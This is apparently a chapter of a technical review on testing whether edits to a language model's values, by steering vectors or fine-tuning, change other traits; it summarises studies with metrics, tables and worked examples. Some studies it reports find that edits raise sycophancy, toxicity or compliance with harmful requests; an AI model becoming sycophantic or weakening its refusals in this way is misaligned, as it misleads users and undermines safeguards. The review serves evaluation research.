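Whole-answer divergence has one advantage that no list of traits can match. If two models give every possible answer with the same probability, they have the same score on every trait, including traits that nobody thought to test. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality extends this to small differences. For any yes-or-no property of an answer, such as whether it refuses the request:

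change in probability ≤ √(D/2)

To guarantee that refusal moved by no more than 2 points on a set of prompts, the average D must therefore be no more than 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. This is very demanding, since even the gentlest edit in Liu and colleagues' CounterFact experiment had a divergence of 0.015 at the first token, which allows a change of almost 9 points. The guarantee also covers only the prompts the evaluator tested.

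A larger divergence shows that something changed but not which trait. An edit that made a model start its answers with "Sure" instead of "Certainly" could produce a higher divergence than one that made it slightly less honest. So divergence can occasionally rule out unintended changes, but it can't replace scores for each trait. It can also identify the prompts on which the model's output changed most, which a person or a judge should then read.

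**Top-k overlap** is easier to interpret than divergence but loses more information. Suppose that after a harmful request, the most likely first token is "Sorry", at 0.9, and the second is "Sure", at 0.1. If an edit swaps these probabilities, the model goes from usually refusing to usually complying, yet the overlap for k = 2 is still 100%. For k = 1 it is 0%, so the result depends heavily on k, which has nothing to do with values. For forced choices, top-1 overlap is the same as the agreement count above, but for free text, divergence is better.

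**General benchmarks** can detect a collapse in abilities but are poor at detecting changes in values. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT's scores on summarising and open questions fell to near zero after edits in two domains. But NeVA and ConVA both averaged 64.1% on MMLU in Llama 3 8B, compared with 65.7% for the unedited model, despite the gap in their leakage ratios. Training on values has also changed other traits while benchmark scores stayed flat. Evaluators should run these benchmarks to check abilities, but not count the results as evidence of selectivity.

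The two historical tests are also worth adapting. For a Conformity edit, the evaluator could put a sentence such as "Rules matter less than people think" before questions about secrets or fraud. Both the edited and original models need to see the sentence, because it might sway the original too. Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak test used a similar principle.

Ripple effects apply less directly to value edits. Changing who someone's mother is logically implies a new grandmother, but lower Conformity does not logically imply lower Tradition. The two values only tend to go together in people, and the evidence that they do so in models is mixed. An evaluator can therefore predict which traits may move and by how much, but shouldn't count it as an error if they don't move.

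The verdicts below are a proposal for value edits.

| Metric or test | Verdict | How to use it for a value edit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to paraphrases | Adapt | Test new situations and other measurement methods as well as rewordings |
| Accuracy against reference answers | Drop | Use only for factual knowledge, on questions the original model answers correctly |
| Agreement with the original model's output | Adapt | Count changed forced choices, and compare with two runs of the original |
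| Preference for the old answer on neighbours | Adapt | Report the change in log-odds on prompts near the boundary |
| Divergence at one token | Adapt | Add it up over whole answers, and score each trait separately |
| Top-k overlap | Drop | For free text, use whole-answer divergence instead |
| General benchmarks | Keep | Report each score separately, as a check on abilities only |
| A statement of the edit before the question | Keep | Give the same statement to the original model |
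| Ripple effects | Adapt | Replace logical consequences with limits written down in advance |
| Leakage between values | Adapt | Report raw changes, and count falls as well as rises |
| One score that combines success and locality | Drop | Report the parts separately |

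## What steering one trait does to others

Steering is the easiest kind of edit to test because an evaluator can switch a vector on and off, so it has produced the most detailed evidence on side effects. A steering vector is likely to change many traits besides the intended one, most of them slightly, and the angles between vectors probably won't show which ones.

### A map of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour affects the others on a list of 67. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, and includes empathy, asking clarifying questions and strictness in refusing. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, and used it only if it reliably moved that behaviour in the intended direction. This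 left 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

Each vector's window of usable strengths ended where answers became too repetitive, or where their perplexity (how surprising the unsteered model finds the text) rose by more than 20%. The slopes described earlier give the change in each judged score per unit of strength, and the size of a side effect is then:

Δ = slope × width of the window

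For instance, if empathy rises by 5 points per unit and the window runs from −0.02 to +0.02, then Δ = 5 × 0.04 = 0.2.

Like the matrix that Abootorabi and colleagues made for Schwartz's values, the result is a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for the random directions mentioned earlier, though that control covered only six pairs and ran at 7.5 times the usual strength. The largest effect in Gemma 3 4B came from steering the model to explain its policies clearly, which also raised initiative, its tendency to volunteer suggestions, by 1.09 points. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In the same model,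 steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

The median overstates the typical effect because it leaves out every link too small to detect, and because Δ measures the change from the strongest push against a behaviour to the strongest push towards it. If the effects are roughly linear, turning a vector up from zero to full strength produces about half of Δ, or 0.10 to 0.13 points at the median. That is still about as large as the equivalence margin of 0.1 in the earlier worked examples. With 30 non-target behaviours like these, an evaluator running a study of similar size should expect 10 to 15 detectable changes.

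A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the table. Initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching rose together while minimal answers and punchy copy fell, or the reverse. Steering one behaviour therefore often makes the model more elaborate or more terse in general. The judge does not seem to have created this pattern. When the same judge scored unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Correcting the steering results for answer length also did not remove the 64% pattern.

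An evaluator of a Conformity edit should therefore score elaboration and initiative, although no theory of values would suggest scoring them. But correcting for elaboration would not remove the other side effects. Other patterns accounted for most of the effect in roughly half of the significant links, especially links to safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

The human validation is the weakest part of the study. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 prominent behaviours, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. Only four behaviours reached the required rank correlation of 0.70 between these ratings and the judge's: detection of harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and use of analogies. The study therefore gives good evidence of how many side effects appear in the judge's scores, but weaker evidence of how many of them readers would notice.

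### Why comparing vectors cannot settle selectivity

Scoring dozens of behaviours takes a lot of work, so developers often instead compute the cosine between the steering vector and the vector for a trait they want to protect. They take a value near zero as a sign that steering won't change that trait.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of behaviour A on behaviour B as of B on A, but side effects often differ by direction. Among the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26%. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter test confirmed all 39 such pairs in that model, 89 of the 90 that could be checked in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

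The raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on held-out behaviours. The best of several refined versions explained 23%, but the best version differed between models, so a developer would have had to measure the side effects first to know which one to use. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

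A second problem is that many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, Venkatesh and Kurapath approximate the change in the model's output as

change in output ≈ αJv

where the matrix J describes how the scores for the next token respond to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, the later layers ignore that direction, so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically.

A cosine check can miss a steering vector's effect on another trait. Suppose, for example, that a model has only two numbers in each activation and its later layers ignore the second. The Conformity vector is (1, 0) and the honesty vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. To protect honesty, a developer replaces the Conformity vector with (1, −0.75), whose cosine with the honesty vector is exactly 0. The new vector still changes honesty as much as the old one did, because the two differ only in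 the number that the later layers ignore.

In real models too, vectors that point in very different directions can have similar effects on a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits in two models by two methods, difference of means and principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation). The cosines between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the target trait never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two sentiment vectors for Llama 3.1 8B had the cosine of −0.54, and their effects differed by 0.19 standard deviations. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* also finds several separate components that can each shift a model's risk-taking.

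Vectors with the same effect on the target trait can still differ in their side effects. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector to the original one, the target trait's classifier score hardly changed, but the scores for the next token changed 54% to 105% as much as they had when the original vector was first applied. So if a developer rebuilds a vector and gets the same effect on Conformity, the evaluator still has to repeat the tests of the other traits.

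### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast that uses only ordinary, unsteered answers:

1. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model. For each answer, they recorded the activations at the layer where steering would occur and at another layer four or five steps later, and had the judge score all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour j, they fitted a linear probe rⱼ that estimates the judged score from the later activation.
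3. They fitted a matrix W that estimates the later activation from the earlier one.
4. They passed the steering vector vᵢ through W and compared the result with the probe:

forecast effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

This forecast can change when the two behaviours swap roles, because each behaviour has both a vector that produces it and a probe that detects it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after W is applied, the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (0, 1). If the probe for disclosure is (0.5, 0.9) and the probe for thoroughness is (0.9, −0.4), steering towards thoroughness should raise disclosure by 0.5, but steering towards disclosure should lower thoroughness by 0.4.

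The method was tested by forecasting each behaviour's effects without using any of its measured side effects. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest forecasts, the forecast sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. Because of noise in the measurements, even a perfect forecast could have reached only 0.79 to 0.91. The correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, and they were lower across all 67.

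The forecast is worse at finding the largest side effects. Some behaviours move a lot whatever a developer steers, and a simple list of them picked out the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did. The forecast flagged a tenth of the pairs, and these included only about a fifth of the largest effects. Where both the forecast and cosine could predict the sign of an effect, the forecast was not clearly better. The difference was 1 to 4 percentage points, which could be chance. The forecast's main advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

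Before the edit, an evaluator can therefore use it to add traits to the list of written predictions, but shouldn't use it as a reason to leave a trait out.

### Steering the Big Five

Many of the 67 behaviours are habits of a good assistant and are quite unlike values. Personality traits are somewhat closer to values. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Schwartz's Conformity matches none of these exactly, but it overlaps with conscientiousness, which also involves following rules, and with agreeableness, which also involves not upsetting people.

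Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered each of five personality traits in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They pushed each trait up and then down, each time asking the model interview questions from a standard personality inventory and having GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They then made the five steering vectors exactly perpendicular to each other and repeated the test. The table shows the score after the upward push minus the score after the downward push, for Llama with perpendicular vectors.

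| Vector used | Change in agreeableness | Change in openness | Change in extraversion | Change in conscientiousness | Change in neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | **3.7** | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Openness | 2.7 | **2.9** | 3.0 | 1.9 | −3.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.3 | 1.9 | **3.0** | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.6 | 1.4 | −1.1 | **2.9** | −2.0 |
| Neuroticism | −3.1 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −2.5 | **3.3** |

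The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. The selectivity ratios for the five rows range from 1.1 to 2.0, about the same as for the invented Edit B. Most of the results in the table are consistent with a single shift between a pleasant, lively, calm character and its opposite. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the vectors move the model along a broad social axis instead of along separate traits.

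Making the vectors perpendicular hardly helped. In Llama, the openness vector's largest side effect shrank from −3.5 to −3.0, while its effect on openness fell from 3.1 to 2.9. This is expected from the two-number example, because vectors that are perpendicular in the activations can still have overlapping effects on the output.

Removing the overlap between trait vectors also had drawbacks. One version of the procedure takes the vectors in order and removes from each whatever it shares with the earlier ones. In Llama, this reversed two of the vectors, so that steering towards conscientiousness lowered the conscientiousness score by 3.00. Every version also reduced fluency. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 out of 5 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had already found that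 the five trait directions were correlated and that making them strictly orthogonal substantially weakened the steering.

A steering vector may work because of the part it shares with other vectors. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the researchers took directions that shift a model's self-described attitude to risk and removed the overlap with other groups of self-report directions. The directions kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed the overlap with one group at a time, but only 7% was left when they removed the overlap with all the groups together.

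### Evidence for small side effects

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a much more optimistic conclusion using persona vectors, which come from an automated method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes 40 questions that should bring the trait out, a scoring rubric, and five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is the difference between its average activations under each kind. The other half of the questions are for testing the vector.

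Feng and colleagues made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and describe them as approximately orthogonal. To test whether the traits were independent, they kept an "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied a "compassionate" one from −1 to 2. At their preferred layer, agreeableness rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale and extraversion by 1.9. The result was similar at four neighbouring layers.

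That is good evidence for one pair in one direction, but it leaves the other pairs untested. The paper's own results include larger side effects. The nervousness vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 without steering to 15.4, while the carelessness vector itself raised it to 83.8. Personality steering also changed how often harmful requests succeeded, from 25.3% without steering to 29.8% with the vector for inventiveness and 20.5% with the vector for its opposite, a preference for routine.

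### Why the studies disagree

The average side effect in the Llama table above is about 54% of the scoring range. The median significant effect in Ong and colleagues' map is 7% to 8% of the range, and the change in extraversion that Feng and colleagues measured is 2%. These figures are roughly comparable because each is the difference between a low and a high setting of the vector.

The difference in how far the studies moved their target traits explains part of the gap. Bhandari and colleagues moved theirs in Llama by 79% of the range on average, while Feng and colleagues moved agreeableness by 13%. But if side effects grew in proportion to the target effect, the ratio of target effect to side effect would be the same in both studies. For agreeableness steering and its side effect on extraversion, the ratio was about 7 in Feng and colleagues' study and 1.5 in the Llama table. So neither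 the size of the target effect nor the choice of trait pair fully explains the gap.

A trait already near the end of its scale also has little room to move further, which can hide side effects. Feng and colleagues measured extraversion while the outgoing vector was already holding it at about 85 out of 100, which may have hidden some of the effect. Assistants start near the end of several scales. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) suggests that ordinary training leaves openness near its ceiling and that instruction tuning makes models highly agreeable and low in neuroticism. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, finds that steering mostly amplifies exaggerated and undesirable styles. In one of its two models, steering raised the score for a hyperbolic style by 42 points on average but did not raise respectfulness at all. A vector that pushes a model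 further towards its default character can therefore look selective because other traits have no room to rise, even though the reversed vector lowers many traits together. An edit that weakens Conformity probably pushes against the default, so evaluators should not rely on tests of the opposite edit.

The judge is the most serious concern with the Big Five table. One model rated all five traits from the same answers, which could produce a halo effect. The fractions in the unrounded results also suggest that each row rests on only eight to ten questions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) adds that LLM judges may score exaggerated answers above subtle ones, and an exaggerated portrayal of an open-minded person might well seem lively and carefree too. Ong and colleagues' test on unsteered answers offers some protection against this problem, but the Big Five study reports nothing similar.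 Feng and colleagues compared their judge with three human experts on 200 answers and found correlations of 0.88 to 0.94. But the experts rated each trait only on answers steered for that trait, so the comparison does not show whether the judge can tell extraversion from agreeableness.

The vectors also came from different material. The Big Five study used a dataset of conversations labelled as high or low in each trait. If the agreeable speakers in it also sounded calm and outgoing, the agreeableness vector would have combined all three qualities. Persona vectors come from prompts written to isolate one trait. No study has varied the training material, dose and judge separately, so we don't know how much each contributes to the disagreement.

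For now, Ong and colleagues' map is the best guide to what an evaluator should expect, because it covers the most behaviours and has the best controls. The Big Five table shows how severe the spillover might be at high steering strengths. All these estimates may also depend on the prompts. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors, so side effects measured on neutral questions may change when a user asks the model to play a character.

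### Loss of coherence

A strongly steered model may stop making sense, and a judge may then record changes in many traits that are all signs of this incoherence. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, studied this in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the persona and separately for coherence. Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they steered the model towards an unusual persona than when they suppressed one.

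Standard checks largely missed the collapse. For five of the six personas, scores on the MMLU exam fell by no more than 0.5% even at strengths where the text had disintegrated. Instruction-following scores declined only at higher strengths than coherence did, and perplexity did not reliably track the loss of coherence. Ong and colleagues relied partly on perplexity to exclude degenerate text, so some of the side effects in their map may reflect answers that had become less coherent without failing the check.

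*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that steering a model towards low openness may make it refuse to interact at all. An evaluator who scored only refusal of harmful requests could mistake this for greater caution. For any steering edit, evaluators should therefore include coherence and refusal of harmless requests among the non-target measures, and report scores at the exact strength the developer intends to use.

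### Methods meant to reduce side effects

Izawa and colleagues argue that steering damages coherence because developers usually add the vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer contributes. In a single layer of each model, they found three attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to all six personas, and they steered only those heads. They then compared the persona scores each method could reach with coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the average was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual method. Steering the heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

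This is a substantial improvement in coherence, but the paper does not measure how steering towards one persona affects the others. The same three heads carry all six personas, so there is little reason to assume that the method separates them.

Other methods deal with interference between traits that a developer steers together. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, orthogonalise the vectors in sequence so that a user can set several traits at once. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, also change how far each vector pushes. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, whereas their method moves each one to a chosen position t along the trait's unit vector u:

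h′ = h + (t − u · h)u

The new method gives a smaller push to an activation that already expresses the trait. For several traits, it rewrites the activation in coordinates with one axis per steering vector, so it can set one coordinate without changing the others. The researchers tested it on pairs of related traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, by varying the strength of one and recording how much the other's score moved. The standard deviation of that movement averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the new method, a reduction of about 45%.

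In Ogasawara and colleagues' example, steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 85.0% to 46.0%, but warmth fell almost as much, from 61.5% to 26.5%. Steering towards warmth at the same time brought warmth back up to 30.0% with the ordinary method and 43.0% with the new one, with sycophancy at 51.5% in both cases. The model was still much less warm than before the edit. They measured only the traits they were steering, and the new coordinates cannot protect a trait that has no axis. The method still steers each trait along its original vector, so any effect of that vector on honesty, for example, would remain.

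*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) adjusts selected internal features to shift one Big Five trait at a time. It measures any loss of general language ability but does not measure changes in the other four traits. It predicts that some of them will shift too, and proposes a benchmark covering all five traits as future work.

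## What training on one value does to others

Fine-tuning a model on one value usually changes others too, and the causes are harder to separate than they are with steering. Examples that express the target value also express other values, and further training can change a model regardless of what the examples contain. The best studies of value training control for only one of these problems.

### Values that rise together

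Arora and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They studied fifteen values, ranging from empathy and honesty to deception and violence, in three base models and five models that already had some training as assistants. After training, each model answered 6,360 requests about political topics such as environmental sustainability, and a language model listed the values each answer expressed.

Training on one value also raised related values. Models trained for creativity often expressed innovation, those trained for empathy expressed understanding, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. Some of this overlap may come from the labels, because the labelling model chose its own words and could call the same quality "creativity" in one answer and "innovation" in the next. An evaluator could check how often the two labels appear together in the unedited model's answers, and if they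 nearly always do, they can't count as two traits.

The training data are another likely cause, because Arora and colleagues selected each pair for its target value and did not limit which other values it expressed. Two stronger models labeled the preferred answers using the list of fifteen values, and found about five in each. Training on a pair chosen for justice may therefore also reward fairness and empathy, and nothing in the training indicates which of these values the developer wanted.

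A developer can measure this problem before training. For any non-target value j:

imbalance = share of pairs with j only in the preferred answer − share with j only in the rejected answer

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is trained on 1,000 preference pairs meant to teach justice. Fairness appears only in the preferred answer in 400 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 100. The imbalance is (400 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.3, so training on these pairs rewards fairness as well as justice. Dropping 300 of the 400 pairs would leave 100 on each side and bring the imbalance to zero. This would not prevent every side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on one behaviour can bring out another associated with the same character.

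The scores are also weak evidence because the same Mistral model chose the training pairs and scored the results. If it mislabeled warmth as honesty, it would select warm answers as honesty data and then score the trained model's warmth as honesty. Honesty would appear to have risen, and the change in warmth would go unnoticed. When Arora and colleagues retrained one model with a different algorithm, the frequencies of expressed values correlated at 0.95 on average with the original ones. This suggests that the pattern of values didn't depend much on the algorithm, but it doesn't rule out labeling errors, because both versions used the same labels.

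The training sets also differed in size, from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, so a comparison between two values is partly a comparison between two amounts of training. Even sets of equal size would not guarantee equally strong edits. Models trained on 3,590 justice pairs expressed justice in about half of their answers, while those trained on 15,758 curiosity pairs expressed curiosity in only 14%. It is better to adjust the training until each edit changes its target value by the same amount. One way is to change β, a DPO setting that limits how far training moves the model. When β was lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, fairness-trained models expressed fairness in 82% of answers, up from 47%.

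The most serious problem is that Arora and colleagues measured side effects in models that were both trained on the value and given a system prompt telling them to express it. The table shows how often three of the assistant models expressed the target value, averaged over all fifteen values.

| Model | Neither | Training only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
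| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B Instruct | 2.8% | 4.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% |

Training alone added less than two percentage points, so the side effects reported for these models may come mostly from the prompt. The base models are better evidence about training. A prompt alone had almost no effect on them. Training alone raised expression from under 2% to 5–11%, and training and a prompt together raised it to 19–27%.

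### Changes that appear whatever the target

Training on any of the fifteen values made the models more empathetic and more validating, meaning more likely to affirm a user's opinions and feelings as legitimate. Arora and colleagues measured this with a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores fourteen human-like behaviours. A few effects were specific to one value. For example, a Mistral model trained for humour more often claimed to have a physical body.

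When training for deception and training for justice have the same side effect, neither value is likely to be its cause. The preference data, the training procedure or the presence of a value prompt is a more plausible cause. A developer could test for these with a sham edit, training on randomly chosen pairs from the same datasets with a system prompt of similar length that names no value. Arora and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, so we can't tell how much of the extra validation a sham edit would have produced.

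*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) suggests that much of the change in non-target traits could come from drift, the effect of training that targets no particular trait. The researchers trained models towards particular traits and estimated drift separately. Drift alone predicted the changes in non-target traits after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with a correlation of 0.58. In Qwen3.5 9B, drift tended to make the assistant more like its base model, so some of what looks like a side effect of a new value may be the loss of earlier training.

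The same study finds that side effects are only partly symmetric. The change in trait A from training on trait B somewhat predicted the change in B from training on A under a form of reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.56), but predicted it poorly under supervised fine-tuning (0.18). An evaluator therefore can't reliably forecast what a Conformity edit will do to honesty by training a model to be dishonest and checking whether Conformity falls.

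Drift may also explain why models trained on Schwartz's values produced toxic text more often in one study. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 copies of Llama 2 7B, each to match a different profile of importance ratings for the ten values. Of these profiles, 140 came from respondents to a European survey. The other 14 were extreme, with one value or one group of related values rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The researchers gave each copy the openings of 3,000 toxic texts and sampled ten continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the ten was toxic averaged 30.9%, compared with 17.0% for the original model.

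The training text consisted of about 8,000 arguments on social issues, and a classifier rated only five samples as more likely toxic than not. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models became less safe because they were expressing their assigned values. This is hard to reconcile with the average toxicity figure, which covers profiles that emphasise opposing values. When the researchers described the profiles in a prompt instead of training on them, the toxicity figure was 17.7%, hardly above the original model's. The prompted models matched their profiles less closely, which might explain part of the gap, but the training itself probably caused most of it.

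In a second test, by contrast, the share of negative continuations about disfavoured social groups rose from 7.6% to 18.5% with training and to 16.3% with the prompt, so the assigned values, or simply playing a person, may have mattered more here.

Choi and colleagues also trained models on unrelated data. The toxicity figure was about 5% after training on grammar correction or general instructions, but 17.6% after training on dialogue summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore has no single effect that can be subtracted from the effect of a value edit. The control for a value edit should use the same text as the edit, in this case the same arguments with the value labels shuffled.

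### Side effects on safety

Arora and colleagues gave their trained and prompted models 500 harmful instructions. The models refused more often when the target value was empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often when it was violence or deception. Refusals fell most when the target was creativity, which a developer would probably consider harmless.

Unequal training may explain why models trained for creativity did worse than those trained for violence. The creativity set had 30,779 pairs, about 48 times as many as the violence set, and the assistant models trained for violence mostly expressed respect and understanding instead. The result still matters for an edit that lowers Conformity. In Schwartz's theory, creativity is part of Self-Direction, which his circle of values allows to rise when Conformity falls, and that rise might come with fewer refusals.

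A single refusal score can also hide changes in opposite directions. Choi and colleagues used regression to relate the strength of each value in 154 models to harmful answers in 25 categories. Models with a higher rating for Power produced more hate speech and discrimination but gave less help with deception, physical violence and invasions of privacy. A higher rating for Stimulation was associated with more discrimination but less help with illegal activity. A higher rating for Conformity was associated with more help with questionable political campaigning, so lowering Conformity would not necessarily weaken every safeguard.

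The individual links are uncertain. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 coefficients, and about a dozen of those would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The psychological explanations came after the results, and Choi and colleagues find the link between Universalism and deception hard to explain. Some links may also come from the particular arguments in the data. The arguments labelled with Power often called for preventing violence, which could be why the models trained on them were less willing to help with violence.

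Choi and colleagues tested three of the links by telling models to disregard the value in question. Telling the value-trained models to disregard Universalism lowered their harmfulness on requests for help with deception from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, while a plain instruction to be safe lowered it to 2.91. The evidence would be stronger if they had also told the models to disregard an unrelated value, because any instruction of this kind might make a model more cautious.

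### Warmth training and accuracy

The clearest case of one trait damaging another comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten responses.

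The warm models made more mistakes on factual questions, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Across these tasks the error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was 5.2 points when the user showed admiration or deference towards the model.

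Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only to 7.0 points. For three of the models, they also trained copies on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. The cold copies' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original to 13 points below it, so training on rewritten conversations does not by itself make a model less accurate. The cold copies are an imperfect control because their style changed too, and directness might have helped them correct the user. But if any retraining tended to cause errors, the cold copies would have shown it.

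The damage mostly did not show up on standard benchmarks. Four of the five models scored about the same as before on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. From these results alone, the warmth edit would have seemed fairly selective.

MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed in Arora and colleagues' experiments either. The researchers suggest that their preference data protected the models' abilities, because developers originally collected those data to improve instruction-following and question answering. That may be right, but training alone had barely changed the target values in their assistant models, so the flat scores are weak evidence of what a stronger edit would do. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell by an average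 of 5.6 in the Llama base model and rose by an average of 4.2 in its instruction-tuned version.

A sensible test of a Conformity edit is to ask the model the same factual questions with and without a stated false belief and an expression of emotion. If the edit works, the model should agree with false beliefs less often. If the model also makes more mistakes on the questions without these additions, the edit has damaged its accuracy.

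### Holding the other values in place

Developers can try to prevent side effects by including the other values in the training data. Nie and colleagues did this when they kept each model's own ratings for non-target values. In effect, their training minimises

Σ loss(f\*(x), 1) over target statements + Σ loss(f\*(x), r(x)) over all other statements

where f\* is the edited model and r(x) is the rating that the original model gave to statement x. The second sum makes up most of the training. Only 55 of the 594 statements concern Conformity, so in that edit about nine examples in ten teach the model to answer as before.

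On statements held out of training, the edits changed the target rating much more than the others. Averaged over edits to all ten values, the target rating fell by 2.26 points in Falcon3 7B, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.57 in Qwen3 8B, while the other ratings moved by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 respectively. Training Falcon3 to give Hedonism a low rating did not change its Hedonism rating, yet its other ratings moved by 0.24 on average. They moved by 0.38 in the Conformity edit, so more than half of that movement may be noise or a general effect of training.

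Nie and colleagues did not train a version without the preserved ratings, so we don't know how much the second sum contributed. *VISA* (2026) compares training with and without preservation in models learning mathematics. Plain fine-tuning moved the values of Qwen3 0.6B by 0.119 on the paper's drift measure. A method that rewarded both mathematical ability and stable values produced significantly less drift in two model sizes, with no loss in mathematics. This is evidence that preservation can work, although the evaluation measured drift, which the method was designed to reduce. The result does not show what happened to traits outside that measure.

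The form of the preservation examples matters too. Nie and colleagues also tried preference training, and for non-target values they kept rewarding statements that affirmed the value over statements that opposed it. Pairs that favour Benevolence may raise it instead of holding it steady, because they don't specify a level to maintain as a rating does.

Preserved ratings also don't guarantee that the edit changes behaviour as intended. Lowering Self-Direction, Achievement, Security, Benevolence or Universalism shifted verdicts on Reddit quarrels in the intended direction in all three models. The original Conformity edit did not, as described earlier, and the survey results didn't reveal this failure. The table also includes results from a stricter way of scoring the same verdicts.

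| Model | Fall in Conformity rating | Verdict shift (points) | Shift under stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.32 | −3.58 | +1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.88 | −2.39 | −2.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.13 | −3.04 | −0.60 |

Each quarrel had one verdict expected from someone who values Conformity highly, one expected from someone who values it little, and a remaining verdict, usually a neutral one. The main score is

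shift = change in P(low) − change in P(high) + ½ × change in P(remaining)

and the stricter score leaves out the last term. Subtracting one from the other shows what happened in Falcon3. The difference is −5.27 points, so the remaining verdict must have lost about 10.5 points of probability. The low-Conformity verdict gained about 6 of these and the high-Conformity verdict about 4. The edit therefore made Falcon3 readier to take a side but only slightly less conforming in the side it took. Since avoiding upset to others is half of Conformity, that readiness could be a real effect of the edit that the main score counted against it. In the other two models, both scores are negative.

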